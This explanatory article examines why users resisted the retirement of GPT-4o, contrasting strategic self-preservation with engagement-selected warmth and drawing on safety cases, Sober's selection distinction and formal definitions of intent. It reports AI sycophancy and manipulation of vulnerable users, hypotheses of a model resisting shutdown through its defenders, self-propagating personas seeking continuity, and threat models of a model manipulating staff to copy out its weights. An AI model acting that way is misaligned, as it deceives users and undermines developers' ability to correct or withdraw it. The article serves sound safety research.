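# Strategic intent and engagement-selected warmth in user resistance to AI model retirement

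## The GPT-4o retirement and the question it raised

User resistance to AI model retirement is pressure from users on a developer to keep a model in service after the developer has decided to withdraw it. The best-known case concerns GPT-4o, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce replies) that OpenAI released in May 2024. It became the default model for most users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and the protests that followed did not change the decision.

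Developers routinely retire models, which they call deprecation. GPT-4o was unusual because many people defended it for its warmth as much as for its usefulness. Many observers trace that warmth to engagement optimisation, which means training or choosing models by signals of user approval or continued use. Winning defenders through warmth is a form of deprecation resistance, a term for anything traceable to a model's behaviour that makes the model harder to retire, whether or not the model aims for this. People who work on AI safety disagree over whether a developer should count such resistance as a hazard when it is unintended. They also disagree over whether to call it manipulation, since some define manipulation by the influencer's intent, some by the outcome, and some by how the influence works on a person.

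### Withdrawal and return, August 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed eight older models from ChatGPT. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted the release notes and pointed out that consumers got no deprecation period. Once an account received GPT-5, GPT-4o disappeared from it, and old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. Developers kept their access through the API, which lets other companies' programs call OpenAI's models.

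The withdrawal seems to have had more to do with product design than with safety. According to Willison, OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with GPT-5, which would choose the right variant for each question. But a week earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o, which it would soon restore, had in some instances fallen short in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

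OpenAI reversed its decision after roughly a day. Users filled a question-and-answer session on Reddit with complaints, and around noon Pacific time on 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied there that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. In another post that day, reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman added that OpenAI would watch usage while it considered how long to offer older models. By 12 August all paying customers had GPT-4o in their menu by default, but free users did not get it back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported Altman's pledge to give "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

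In its January 2026 retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had given way to the protest because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI said the same feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to controls that let users set how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

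### The retirement of February 2026

OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, announcing it on 29 January 2026 and removing the model on 13 February as planned. In a press release of 10 February, the #keep4o campaign (2026) accused the company of breaking public promises about the model's longevity and of failing to give the notice Altman had pledged.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because the improvements to newer models were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The result depends heavily on the number of users assumed. Willison put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000.

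Campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure. Their petition for the model's release, *Save GPT-4o*, called it skewed because ChatGPT had for months automatically switched people to GPT-5 variants and because free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The objection is fair, because the figure is the share of all users who chose GPT-4o over the default, and most users did not have that choice. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT (a made-up share, for illustration), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. That would still be a small minority, but the figure does not measure how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if everyone could select it and no model were the default.

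The main petition, on Change.org, asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API. It dates from April 2025, before the first withdrawal, and passed 20,000 signatures around the time of the second. La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026) put the count above 21,000 on 16 February. The fullest account of the campaign, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), reported that it had reached 23,930 by 11 October. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) published that article, and the news site ITHome also ran it.

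The user mobilisation, meaning organised or mass pressure by users on a developer, went beyond signatures. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, relaying a Wired report, described threats to cancel subscriptions by members of online communities in China, where people reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks. Others reportedly wrote to investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank. On 28 February some thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards and several hundred paper cranes, according to ITHome.

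Protest alone does not show that users resisted a model's retirement because of its warmth. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, users complained again, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reported. Several missed its writing or intelligence, and one called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research. People object to losing tools that work for them. Any resistance that warmth added in GPT-4o's case came on top of that ordinary objection, and a count of signatures cannot separate the two.

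### From restoration to the weights

Over time the campaigners asked for less. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT answered some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model even though they had selected GPT-4o, and they petitioned OpenAI to stop. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly defended the switching as a safety mechanism. After the January announcement, campaigners began asking for GPT-4o's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Save GPT-4o* proposed releasing the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence. It had drawn 472 signatures by October, compared with nearly 24,000 for keeping the model in service.

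In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. It cited OpenAI's August 2024 safety assessment, in which the company had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy. If OpenAI would not release the weights, the coalition wanted a public promise that it would not delete the model. On 7 October 2026 a long-time supporter known as BlueBeba published a plan for "archival open weights". According to 量子位 (QbitAI), he wanted only the finished model, without training data, training methods or internal tools, so that OpenAI would no longer have to run it for anyone. OpenAI had not replied to these requests when QbitAI's article appeared.

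Some of the requests would limit retirement much more than others. A promise to store the weights would still let the developer keep the model out of use. Anthropic, a rival developer, made such a promise for its public models in November 2025. If OpenAI released the weights publicly, anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy, and OpenAI could not recall it. Retirement would then mean only that OpenAI itself had stopped serving GPT-4o.

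Access through the API outlasted access through ChatGPT, but it is ending too. Early on, OpenAI withdrew the version that many campaigners liked best, a text-focused one tuned for chat. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported the planned withdrawal in November 2025. Several dated snapshots, or fixed versions of the model, remained. In mid-2026, OpenAI still told users in its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that GPT-4o would continue in the API and that it would give advance notice of any change. It gave that notice on 14 October 2026, a week after BlueBeba's plan. As of 18 November 2026, two general-purpose GPT-4o snapshots still work, and OpenAI will shut both down on 14 January 2027.

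| Route to GPT-4o | End of access | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free accounts | From 7 August 2025, as GPT-5 reached each account | Willison |
| ChatGPT, paid accounts | 13 February 2026, after a gap of some days in August 2025 | OpenAI |
| API, chat-tuned version | February 2026 | VentureBeat |
| Custom GPTs (tailored chatbots) for business, enterprise and education customers | 3 April 2026 | OpenAI |
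| API, first snapshot (May 2024) | 23 October 2026 | 量子位 (QbitAI) |
| API, snapshots of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | OpenAI |
| API, audio and real-time variants | 20 January 2027 | OpenAI |

OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last general-purpose snapshots. Its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and its listing doesn't explain the shorter period. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep a model after its shutdown date, so a few private deployments could continue past January.

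### What a safety case is, and why retirement matters to one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system poses acceptably low risk in a given deployment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. The writer breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. A reader can then challenge any of these claims and see which others depend on it.

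For a public chatbot, the top-level claim might be that the model, with its present filters and users, is very unlikely to cause serious harm. One supporting claim would be that tests before release found dangerous behaviour to be rare. But no test can cover everything that hundreds of millions of people will type, so the developer needs two more claims: that monitoring after release will catch what the tests missed, and that the developer can and will then withdraw the model quickly. Retirement is the fallback if the other claims turn out to be wrong. If it is slow or uncertain, the developer has to rely on the tests for more assurance than they were designed to provide.

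GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT, for at least some users, for 190 days after OpenAI first withdrew it. If a safety case assumed that a model would be withdrawn within two days after monitoring revealed a fault, a delay of that length would multiply the assumed period of exposure by almost a hundred. Fewer people would be exposed, though, since OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers.

GPT-4o is an imperfect test of this, for two reasons. First, OpenAI was able to withdraw the model. It removed GPT-4o from consumer accounts on the day it chose and could have left it off, but reversed the decision under pressure from customers. Second, OpenAI had not presented the withdrawal as an emergency. In April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it went along with plainly dangerous decisions, the company rolled the update back within days. The events of August 2025 therefore don't show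 that OpenAI would have restored a model it had just declared dangerous. It does seem right to draw the weaker lesson that a safety case relying on withdrawal has to show both that the developer can withdraw the model and that it will do so when many users object.

### Two hypotheses about one event

In autumn 2025, the alignment researcher Abram Demski posted a rumour in *abramdemski's Shortform* on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. The rumour was that someone in a high position had lost touch with reality through conversations with an AI. In passing, and partly in the words of the person who had told him the story, Demski claimed that GPT-4o had resisted shutdown in real life, whereas other models had done so only in hypothetical experiments. He wrote that OpenAI shut it down and its "brainwashed minions" got it back online.

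A commenter asked him to separate two hypotheses. The first was that a particular model tried to keep itself running, acted across many instances (running copies of the model) to do so, and succeeded. The second was that OpenAI over-tuned a model into a sycophant, which agrees with and flatters people more than the truth or their interests warrant, and that people liked it and protested when OpenAI moved to switch it off. Under the second hypothesis, the model never had a strategic goal that spanned its instances. The commenter believed the second and thought that most people did too. The commenter warned that people who talk as if the first were true may not be taken seriously by anyone if an AI later does that kind of thing.

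The first hypothesis attributes strategic intent to the model, meaning that it acts as it does because it expects to bring about an outcome it pursues, here its own continued operation. The second requires only an engagement-selected disposition, which is a stable tendency, such as warmth or flattery, that a model has because the tendency scored well on engagement signals.

Demski accepted the correction and supposed that the story was mostly about a sycophantic model that some people really liked. He still did not think the episode was harmless, because it had demonstrated a capability that a later system might use while actually plotting to avoid shutdown. A less calculating system might repeat the GPT-4o story simply because it had become a familiar pattern in text, and people with bad intentions might train such a model on purpose. That November, VentureBeat reported one man's similar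 view that the movement to save GPT-4o was itself evidence of the problem.

Others in the thread doubted that the two hypotheses covered every possibility. One commenter insisted that GPT-4o had itself orchestrated the campaign, "albeit across many disconnected instances", and pointed to its writing style in the posts. The style is weak evidence for orchestration, because upset users would naturally ask their favourite chatbot how to save it, and a chatbot that tends to support whatever its user wants would help them write the appeal. That explains the posts without any plan, but it does give the model a more active part than being liked. Another commenter raised the possibility of selection over time. If models that happen to win defenders stay in service longer, the models in use will increasingly resist retirement, and accident and strategy may become harder to distinguish.

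People have taken four positions on the case. The first is that safety cases should cover only strategic manipulation, where a model acts to bring about an outcome it pursues. The second is that influence strong enough to reverse a retirement is a hazard whatever caused it. The third is that a model manipulates people when it influences them by bypassing or disregarding their reasoning, whatever its aim or the outcome. The fourth is that user campaigns are legitimate pressure, and a developer should respond to these users as it would to any other customers.

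## How training on user approval can produce a model that users defend

If GPT-4o had no plan to stay in service, something else has to explain why so many people fought to keep it. In spring 2025, a few months before it first withdrew the model, OpenAI gave much of the explanation in two statements about an overly flattering update it had just rolled back.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on large amounts of text, and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users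 like the answer.

In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that several changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

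A shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed short-term feedback. It said the company had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may not make users less attached. A long-term signal would count against flattery that some users might tire of after a month, but it would also reward the fondness that others might have developed by then, and more directly than a thumbs-up on a single answer does.

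OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users, and people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. It later called that the wrong decision.

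The often-repeated claim that OpenAI picked this version because it brought users back most often comes from a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which the newspaper interviewed more than forty current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the newspaper that users in these tests preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, but OpenAI released it anyway.

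The two accounts agree that good user numbers outweighed the doubts of people who had tried the model by hand, but they differ on details. OpenAI listed usage patterns among the things it measures in A/B tests but did not say that daily return decided the matter, so that claim comes only from the employees. OpenAI also wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, whereas three employees said that Model Behavior had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. The return rate helped OpenAI choose among finalists that had already done well on other tests, a smaller role than the popular version of the story suggests.

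HH was not the model that users defended in August. It lasted only days, and OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out that these included GG. Hundreds of millions of people now had GG as their default again. Blatant flattery seems to put many people off, and GPT-4o's defenders seem to have grown attached to a milder form of it.

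### Four levels of selection

Selection happened twice in the April episode. Reward signals favoured some answers over others during training, and then OpenAI chose one finished version over the rest. Selection can also happen after a model's release, when a developer decides which models to keep and when users share a model's characters with each other.

| Level | What competes | What decides |
|---|---|---|
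| Weight updates | Possible answers to a prompt | Reward signals, including users' ratings |
| Choice of version | Candidate versions of a model | Test scores, A/B results, staff judgement |
| Keeping or retiring | Models already in service | Cost, usage, safety, complaints |
| Spread of personas | Characters that a model plays for its users | Whether people copy them and pass them on |

Retirement is a factor only when the developer decides whether to keep a model. A thumbs-up rates one answer, and an A/B test compares ratings and visits over a short period, so neither contains information about whether OpenAI will later withdraw the model. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows that user pressure can affect which models stay in service, but it isn't evidence that training had taught GPT-4o to produce that pressure.

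How developers choose among model versions may come to matter more. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* takes OpenAI's purchase of Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, as a possible sign of this. The essay describes a developer that constantly tests new tunings, instructions and features on some of its users, and releases a change only if enough of them stay. Models would then get better at keeping users even if no reward signal measured return visits, because the developer would discard the versions that were worse at it.

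### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Whether OpenAI's methods selected for user campaigns depends on the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for". The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober explained it with his young son's toy in *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory* (1984). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of perforated discs, with smaller holes towards the bottom. When someone shakes it, the smallest balls fall all the way down and larger ones stop higher up. The smallest balls happen to be the black ones, so all the black balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection of black balls, but selection for smallness only, because size is what lets a ball through and a small ball of any other colour would have fallen just as far.

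In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that selection for a trait requires either an agent who chooses with that trait in mind or general laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replied that causal facts are enough. The toy sorts by size because of how it works, whatever anybody intends. He added that any general rule about which traits are fitter has to specify the environment, since a trait that helps in one setting may do nothing in another.

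Training chatbots on thumbs-up ratings selects for whatever makes users press the button, which probably includes warmth. If warm models also acquire users who will protest their withdrawal, the training will also end up selecting models with loyal defenders. That loyalty is a by-product, because users' future willingness to defend a model does nothing to earn it the ratings.

That would change if defended models stayed in service longer because people defended them, and if developers copied the survivors' style into later models. User mobilisation would then help a style persist, and there would be selection for mobilisation in Sober's sense, even if no model or developer wanted it. The developer's response to protest is part of the selective environment, so a company that never gives way would not create this selection.

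### Two versions of one chatbot

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. A developer has two equally useful versions of a chatbot, Plain and Warm. In an A/B test, more of Warm's users come back each day, so the developer launches Warm. The table compares what happens after Warm's launch with what would have happened if the developer had launched Plain.

| Invented figures | Plain | Warm |
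|---|---|---|
| Test tasks completed | 80% | 80% |
| Users who return on a given day | 50% | 53% |
| Users after launch | 100 million | 100 million |
| Users who become attached | 100,000 (0.1%) | 300,000 (0.3%) |
| Attached users who protest at retirement (one in ten) | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Others who protest at losing a useful tool | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All protesters | 20,000 | 40,000 |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI found signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users.

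Suppose the developer reverses any retirement that more than 30,000 people protest. It would have retired Plain on schedule, but it brings Warm back. For the second generation, it builds three candidates in Warm's style, some slightly warmer than others. The warmest does best in the A/B test and is released to another 100 million users, of whom 0.4%, or 400,000 people, become attached to it. When the developer tries to retire this model, 40,000 of those attached users and 10,000 other people protest, a quarter more than protested Warm's retirement.

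Nobody in this example set out to make a model that users would defend. The reward signals scored answers, staff chose the version that people came back to, users missed something they had grown fond of, and managers counted complaints. No step requires the model to represent its own retirement, let alone pursue a goal of avoiding it. The example does not rule out that some real model has such a goal. Experiments with models trained on user feedback bear somewhat on that question.

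So far the example contains no selection for mobilisation. If the developer had ignored the protest and retired Warm on schedule, it would still have built the successor in Warm's style, because of the 53%. The protest kept Warm in service longer but did not affect the next generation.

Detecting selection for mobilisation requires comparing versions that users approve of equally but protest over to different degrees. Suppose two warm versions both have a return rate of 53%. When the developer withdraws them, 40,000 people protest over the first and 15,000 over the second, perhaps because the first is readier to help users write appeals. The developer restores only the first, and its designers model the successor on it because it is still in service. Protest therefore determines which style survives, and the successor may also inherit the readiness to help with appeals.

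### What later models inherited

OpenAI copied GPT-4o's warm style in later models, drawing on feedback from its users. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), which announced a new model on 12 November, called the most-used variant "now warmer" and explained that users wanted AI to be enjoyable to talk to. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted as background that users had openly rebelled when ChatGPT's personality changed. On 22 January 2026, a week before OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, it changed the standing instructions of the next model, GPT-5.2, to make the default personality more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Staff can therefore carry warmth from one model to the next, and in January a change of instructions was enough to do so.

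It is harder to show that protest caused the copying. In October 2025 Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that his message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That goal gave OpenAI a reason to make its models warmer even if GPT-4o's admirers had left without protesting. If the goal led to the copying, then the copying was another round of selection for approval.

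Warmth and users' defense have also done little to help any model survive since August 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 over its users' objections. The warmer GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI, less than four months after its release. Copying GPT-4o's style into newer models may even have made it easier to retire, since OpenAI justified the withdrawal partly by saying that newer models now had the improvements its users had asked for. If users can find the same style in a successor, the style persists but each particular model becomes easier to replace. The record fits one clear instance, in August 2025, of a model surviving because people defended it, but does not show that this process has continued.

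### Personas that spread between users

Users can also do the selecting, by copying personas, the characters that a model plays. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes a manual search of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and elsewhere. Lopez found a recurring type of persona that talked mystically about spirals and its own awakening. Users acted on these personas' behalf by posting prompts that would bring out similar personas in other people's chats, saving files from which a persona could be restored, and campaigning for AI rights.

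The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o. Lopez found almost no matching cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, so Lopez mainly blamed the 27 March update rather than the notorious one a month later. This agrees with later reporting that the March version was already sycophantic.

Lopez called these relationships parasitic when they harmed the user, but stressed that parasites in nature seldom intend harm and are only following their instincts. A model could likewise harm users without intending to if it happened to produce ideas that people like to pass on. Lopez also considered deliberate parasites and even an early attempt at takeover, but thought it most likely that the behaviour was mostly emergent and that the personas were typically not malicious. The evidence comes from people who chose to post in public, so it cannot show how many others had similar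 conversations or how those turned out.

One reader objected that Lopez had left out what the users believed. The reader argued that people who think they have met a sentient being in distress will naturally try to help it, so misguided altruism explains their behaviour better than infection does. Lopez replied that a relationship can be parasitic even if the user has good motives, and that users were often also motivated by an inflated sense of self-importance, which the AI had encouraged. The reader's point still matters, because nobody can predict which personas will spread without some account of why people pass on this material but ignore most of what a chatbot tells them.

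In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas extends the biological comparison and asks what it would predict. He describes what spreads as a pattern of information that can live in both people and models, and the persona as more like a symptom of it. A persona's intentions are then a poor guide to the danger, because it may sincerely favour peaceful coexistence while the pattern behind it spreads by exploiting people.

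Douglas expected the harm to depend on how a pattern spreads. If it persists through a long private relationship, the user has to stay well enough to keep talking, so selection should favour mild effects. If it spreads through users' posts, they need to function only long enough to post. If it spreads by getting into the training data of future models, it no longer depends on the user after the upload. He predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, and that traits which help transmission, such as seeking continuity and advocating AI rights, would outlast the spirals and symbols. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, he would take that as evidence against strong selection. It is now late 2026, and checking the prediction would require a survey at least as broad as Lopez's.

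If Douglas is right, these patterns should do the least harm to people in long private relationships with a model, who also have the most to lose from its withdrawal. A pattern that can move to another company's model, as Lopez saw some do, would also be able to survive GPT-4o's retirement. Selection among personas may therefore favour talk of AI rights and continuity in general without favouring a campaign for any particular model.

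Some doubt that the personas evolve by Darwinian selection. One critic of Douglas argued that a model's tendencies come from training, which adjusts weights to predict text or to raise reward, and that computers then copy the finished weights without errors, so the copies lack the variation that natural selection needs. On this view, the personas' behavior is a side effect of training. The critic is right about the weights, but the objection is weaker against the patterns Douglas had in mind, because people edit and recombine prompts before reposting them. Douglas conceded that this mixing might keep stable strains from forming, and that developers replace the underlying models within months, which could end many lineages.

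The argument about retirement holds whether or not any persona evolves. Sober's toy selects for size even though the balls in it have no offspring. Similarly, a developer that keeps a model because people defended it, and then copies its manner, is itself selecting for that manner.

Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had stumbled by luck on a tactic that got it restored, but she later became less sure that it was luck. Even if it was an accident, she wrote, "future models will know it works". This possibility involves no selection, and it is close to Demski's worry that a later system might use the same tactic on purpose.

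## The view that safety cases should cover only strategic manipulation

Some people think a safety case should only require a developer to show that its model will not manipulate people in pursuit of the model's own aims. On this view, popularity that nobody planned is a matter for the product team. People who hold this view can accept that unplanned influence may be harmful, but still think it is a different kind of problem, and that mixing the two makes strategic manipulation, the more dangerous one, harder to handle.

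### A framework for models with aims of their own

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, July 2025) sets out a safety case framework with this narrow scope, but does not argue that a wider scope would be wrong. It was published a month before OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. The paper defines a misaligned AI system as one that autonomously pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. A manipulation attack is an attempt by such a system to sway employees of the company that built it towards outcomes that benefit the system but harm the employees or the company. The framework addresses internal deployment, in which the company uses the model for its own research and other work.

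The main worry is that a model might escape by talking an employee into giving it wider access or copying its weights to an outside server. In one example, the developer claims that the probability of the model copying out its own weights is at most one in a million per year. A conventional safety case would support this with a claim about hacking. Dassanayake and colleagues add a separate claim that the model will not escape by manipulating staff.

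The developer can defend that claim by arguing that the model lacks the skill to manipulate staff successfully (an inability argument), that safeguards would stop a capable model that tried (a control argument), or that a capable model would not try (a trustworthiness argument).

GPT-4o's case falls outside this framework because the campaigners were customers and because most observers doubt that the model had any aim that the campaign served. Extending the framework to customers would be easy, since a model that wanted to stay in service might find it easier to win over a million users than a few engineers. It would be harder to extend it to influence without an aim. For example, a trustworthiness argument concerns what a model would attempt, so it makes little sense for an unintended side effect.

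In one of the framework's examples, Dassanayake and colleagues imagine employees who advocate passionately for a model in good faith, because it has persuaded them that its interests matter morally and that safety measures deny it a freedom it deserves. If a misaligned model uses those arguments disingenuously to get free, this is a manipulation attack. Another employee might reach the same conviction after months of talking to a model that simply agreed with everything, and might switch off the same safeguards. Because that model had no such aim, this would not be an attack, and a safety case limited to attacks would contain no claim about it.

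### What intent adds to the idea of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sorted existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They were interested in manipulation that a system's designers had not intended, so "intent" means the system's intent. In their sense, a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has a mind.

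| Axis | Question | GPT-4o and its defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Did training reward the behaviour? | Probably for warmth; no evidence that it did for user campaigns |
| Intent | Does the system act as if it were planning towards an objective? | Disputed; most observers doubt that it planned to stay in service |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is influencing them? | Partly; users could see the warmth but not how ratings had shaped it |
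| Harm | Does the influence leave people worse off? | Disputed, and probably different for different users |

A system can have an incentive to manipulate people without having learned to do so. Training may be too short, or the system may learn another way to earn reward. Carroll and colleagues thought a notion of intent could identify the systems that reliably act on their incentives.

Carroll and colleagues saw problems both with requiring intent in a definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it should be required, so a developer would struggle to reduce manipulation by targeting intent. But a definition without intent may be too broad. A system that is still trying out actions during training might by accident do something covert, harmful and well rewarded, and never make a habit of it. Carroll and colleagues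 thought a definition that counted this as manipulation would be somewhat too lax.

This reason for requiring intent does not quite fit GPT-4o, whose warmth was a stable tendency that training had strengthened. A tendency that training has selected lies between the accidents and the deliberate patterns that Carroll and colleagues wanted to separate. A definition could exclude accidents by requiring consistent behaviour, without also requiring a plan.

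Many current definitions still include an aim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to identify the harmful kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reserves the term for "deliberately" bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. Anyone who applies either definition to a chatbot has to decide what it means for a chatbot to have a goal or act deliberately.

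### A formal account of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that researchers can test on behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is what makes its action better than some alternative. The alternative would serve the agent equally well if it were certain to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would light the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he foresees its destruction but does not intend it.

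In the formal version, a causal diagram represents the agent's decision, the chance events around it and a utility, which is a number for how good the result is for the agent. Let π be the policy (the rule of behaviour) that the agent follows, π′ an alternative policy, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if, for some π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

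and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. The left side is the utility that the agent expects from what it does. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y came about anyway. The requirement that Y be as small as possible keeps out side effects such as Alice's car.

The same requirement applies to the circumstances in which the outcomes are fixed. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that shows addictive videos to maximise watch time. The recommender intends the user to watch, because any other policy would be as good if the user were certain to watch. If the user has fallen asleep with the app running, the recommender does not intend that viewing, because it would have happened whatever the recommender showed.

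For GPT-4o, the natural question is whether the model would have behaved differently if its survival had been guaranteed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot can be warm or plain. If it is warm, users approve 80% of the time and it has a 60% chance of still being in service next year. If it is plain, those figures fall to 70% and 50%. For simplicity, assume that approval and survival do not affect each other, and that a model gets one point of utility for each outcome it values. An outcome is "guaranteed" if it happens in every case where warmth would have produced it.

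| What the model values | Warm | Plain | Plain, approval guaranteed | Plain, survival guaranteed | Plain, both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Survival only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

A model that values only approval still has the same reason to be warm after its survival is guaranteed. It is warm to win approval, and any campaign to save it is a side effect. A model that values only survival has no reason to be warm once its survival is guaranteed, so its earlier warmth was intended to help it survive.

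A model that values both survival and approval would stay warm even if its survival were guaranteed, because it would still want approval. A researcher who asked only the simple question would therefore wrongly conclude that the model did not intend to secure its survival. Under the full definition, the model intends both outcomes, because plainness becomes as good as warmth only when both are guaranteed. Applying the definition properly would require checking many combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues concede is infeasible in practice.

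GPT-4o was warm in ordinary conversations, even in months when OpenAI had announced no plan to retire it. A model that pursued only approval would behave this way, but so would one that also tried to avoid retirement. GPT-4o's training favours the first explanation. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The ratings used in training provide such a path through approval, but there is no evidence that any reward signal depended on whether OpenAI later kept the model.

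Training is only indirect evidence, however, because a system may come to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin that is by default at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on towards the end of the level, so it had not been going there to collect the coin.

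The formal account also shows that supporters of the narrow view need to specify which aims bring a model into scope. GPT-4o may have intended to win approval without intending to survive. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment as evidence that current models manipulate strategically. In it, models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users into giving good ratings, while behaving appropriately with others. If those models count as strategic, training on approval can produce the kind of manipulation that a narrow safety case covers, and only the resulting user campaigns remain outside it.

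### The difficulty of measuring intent

Ward and colleagues also gave a behavioural version of their definition, in which a researcher guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They tested GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, by instructing it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped if the user had already said "banana", and kept hinting if the user said "apple". By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana", which matches its instructions.

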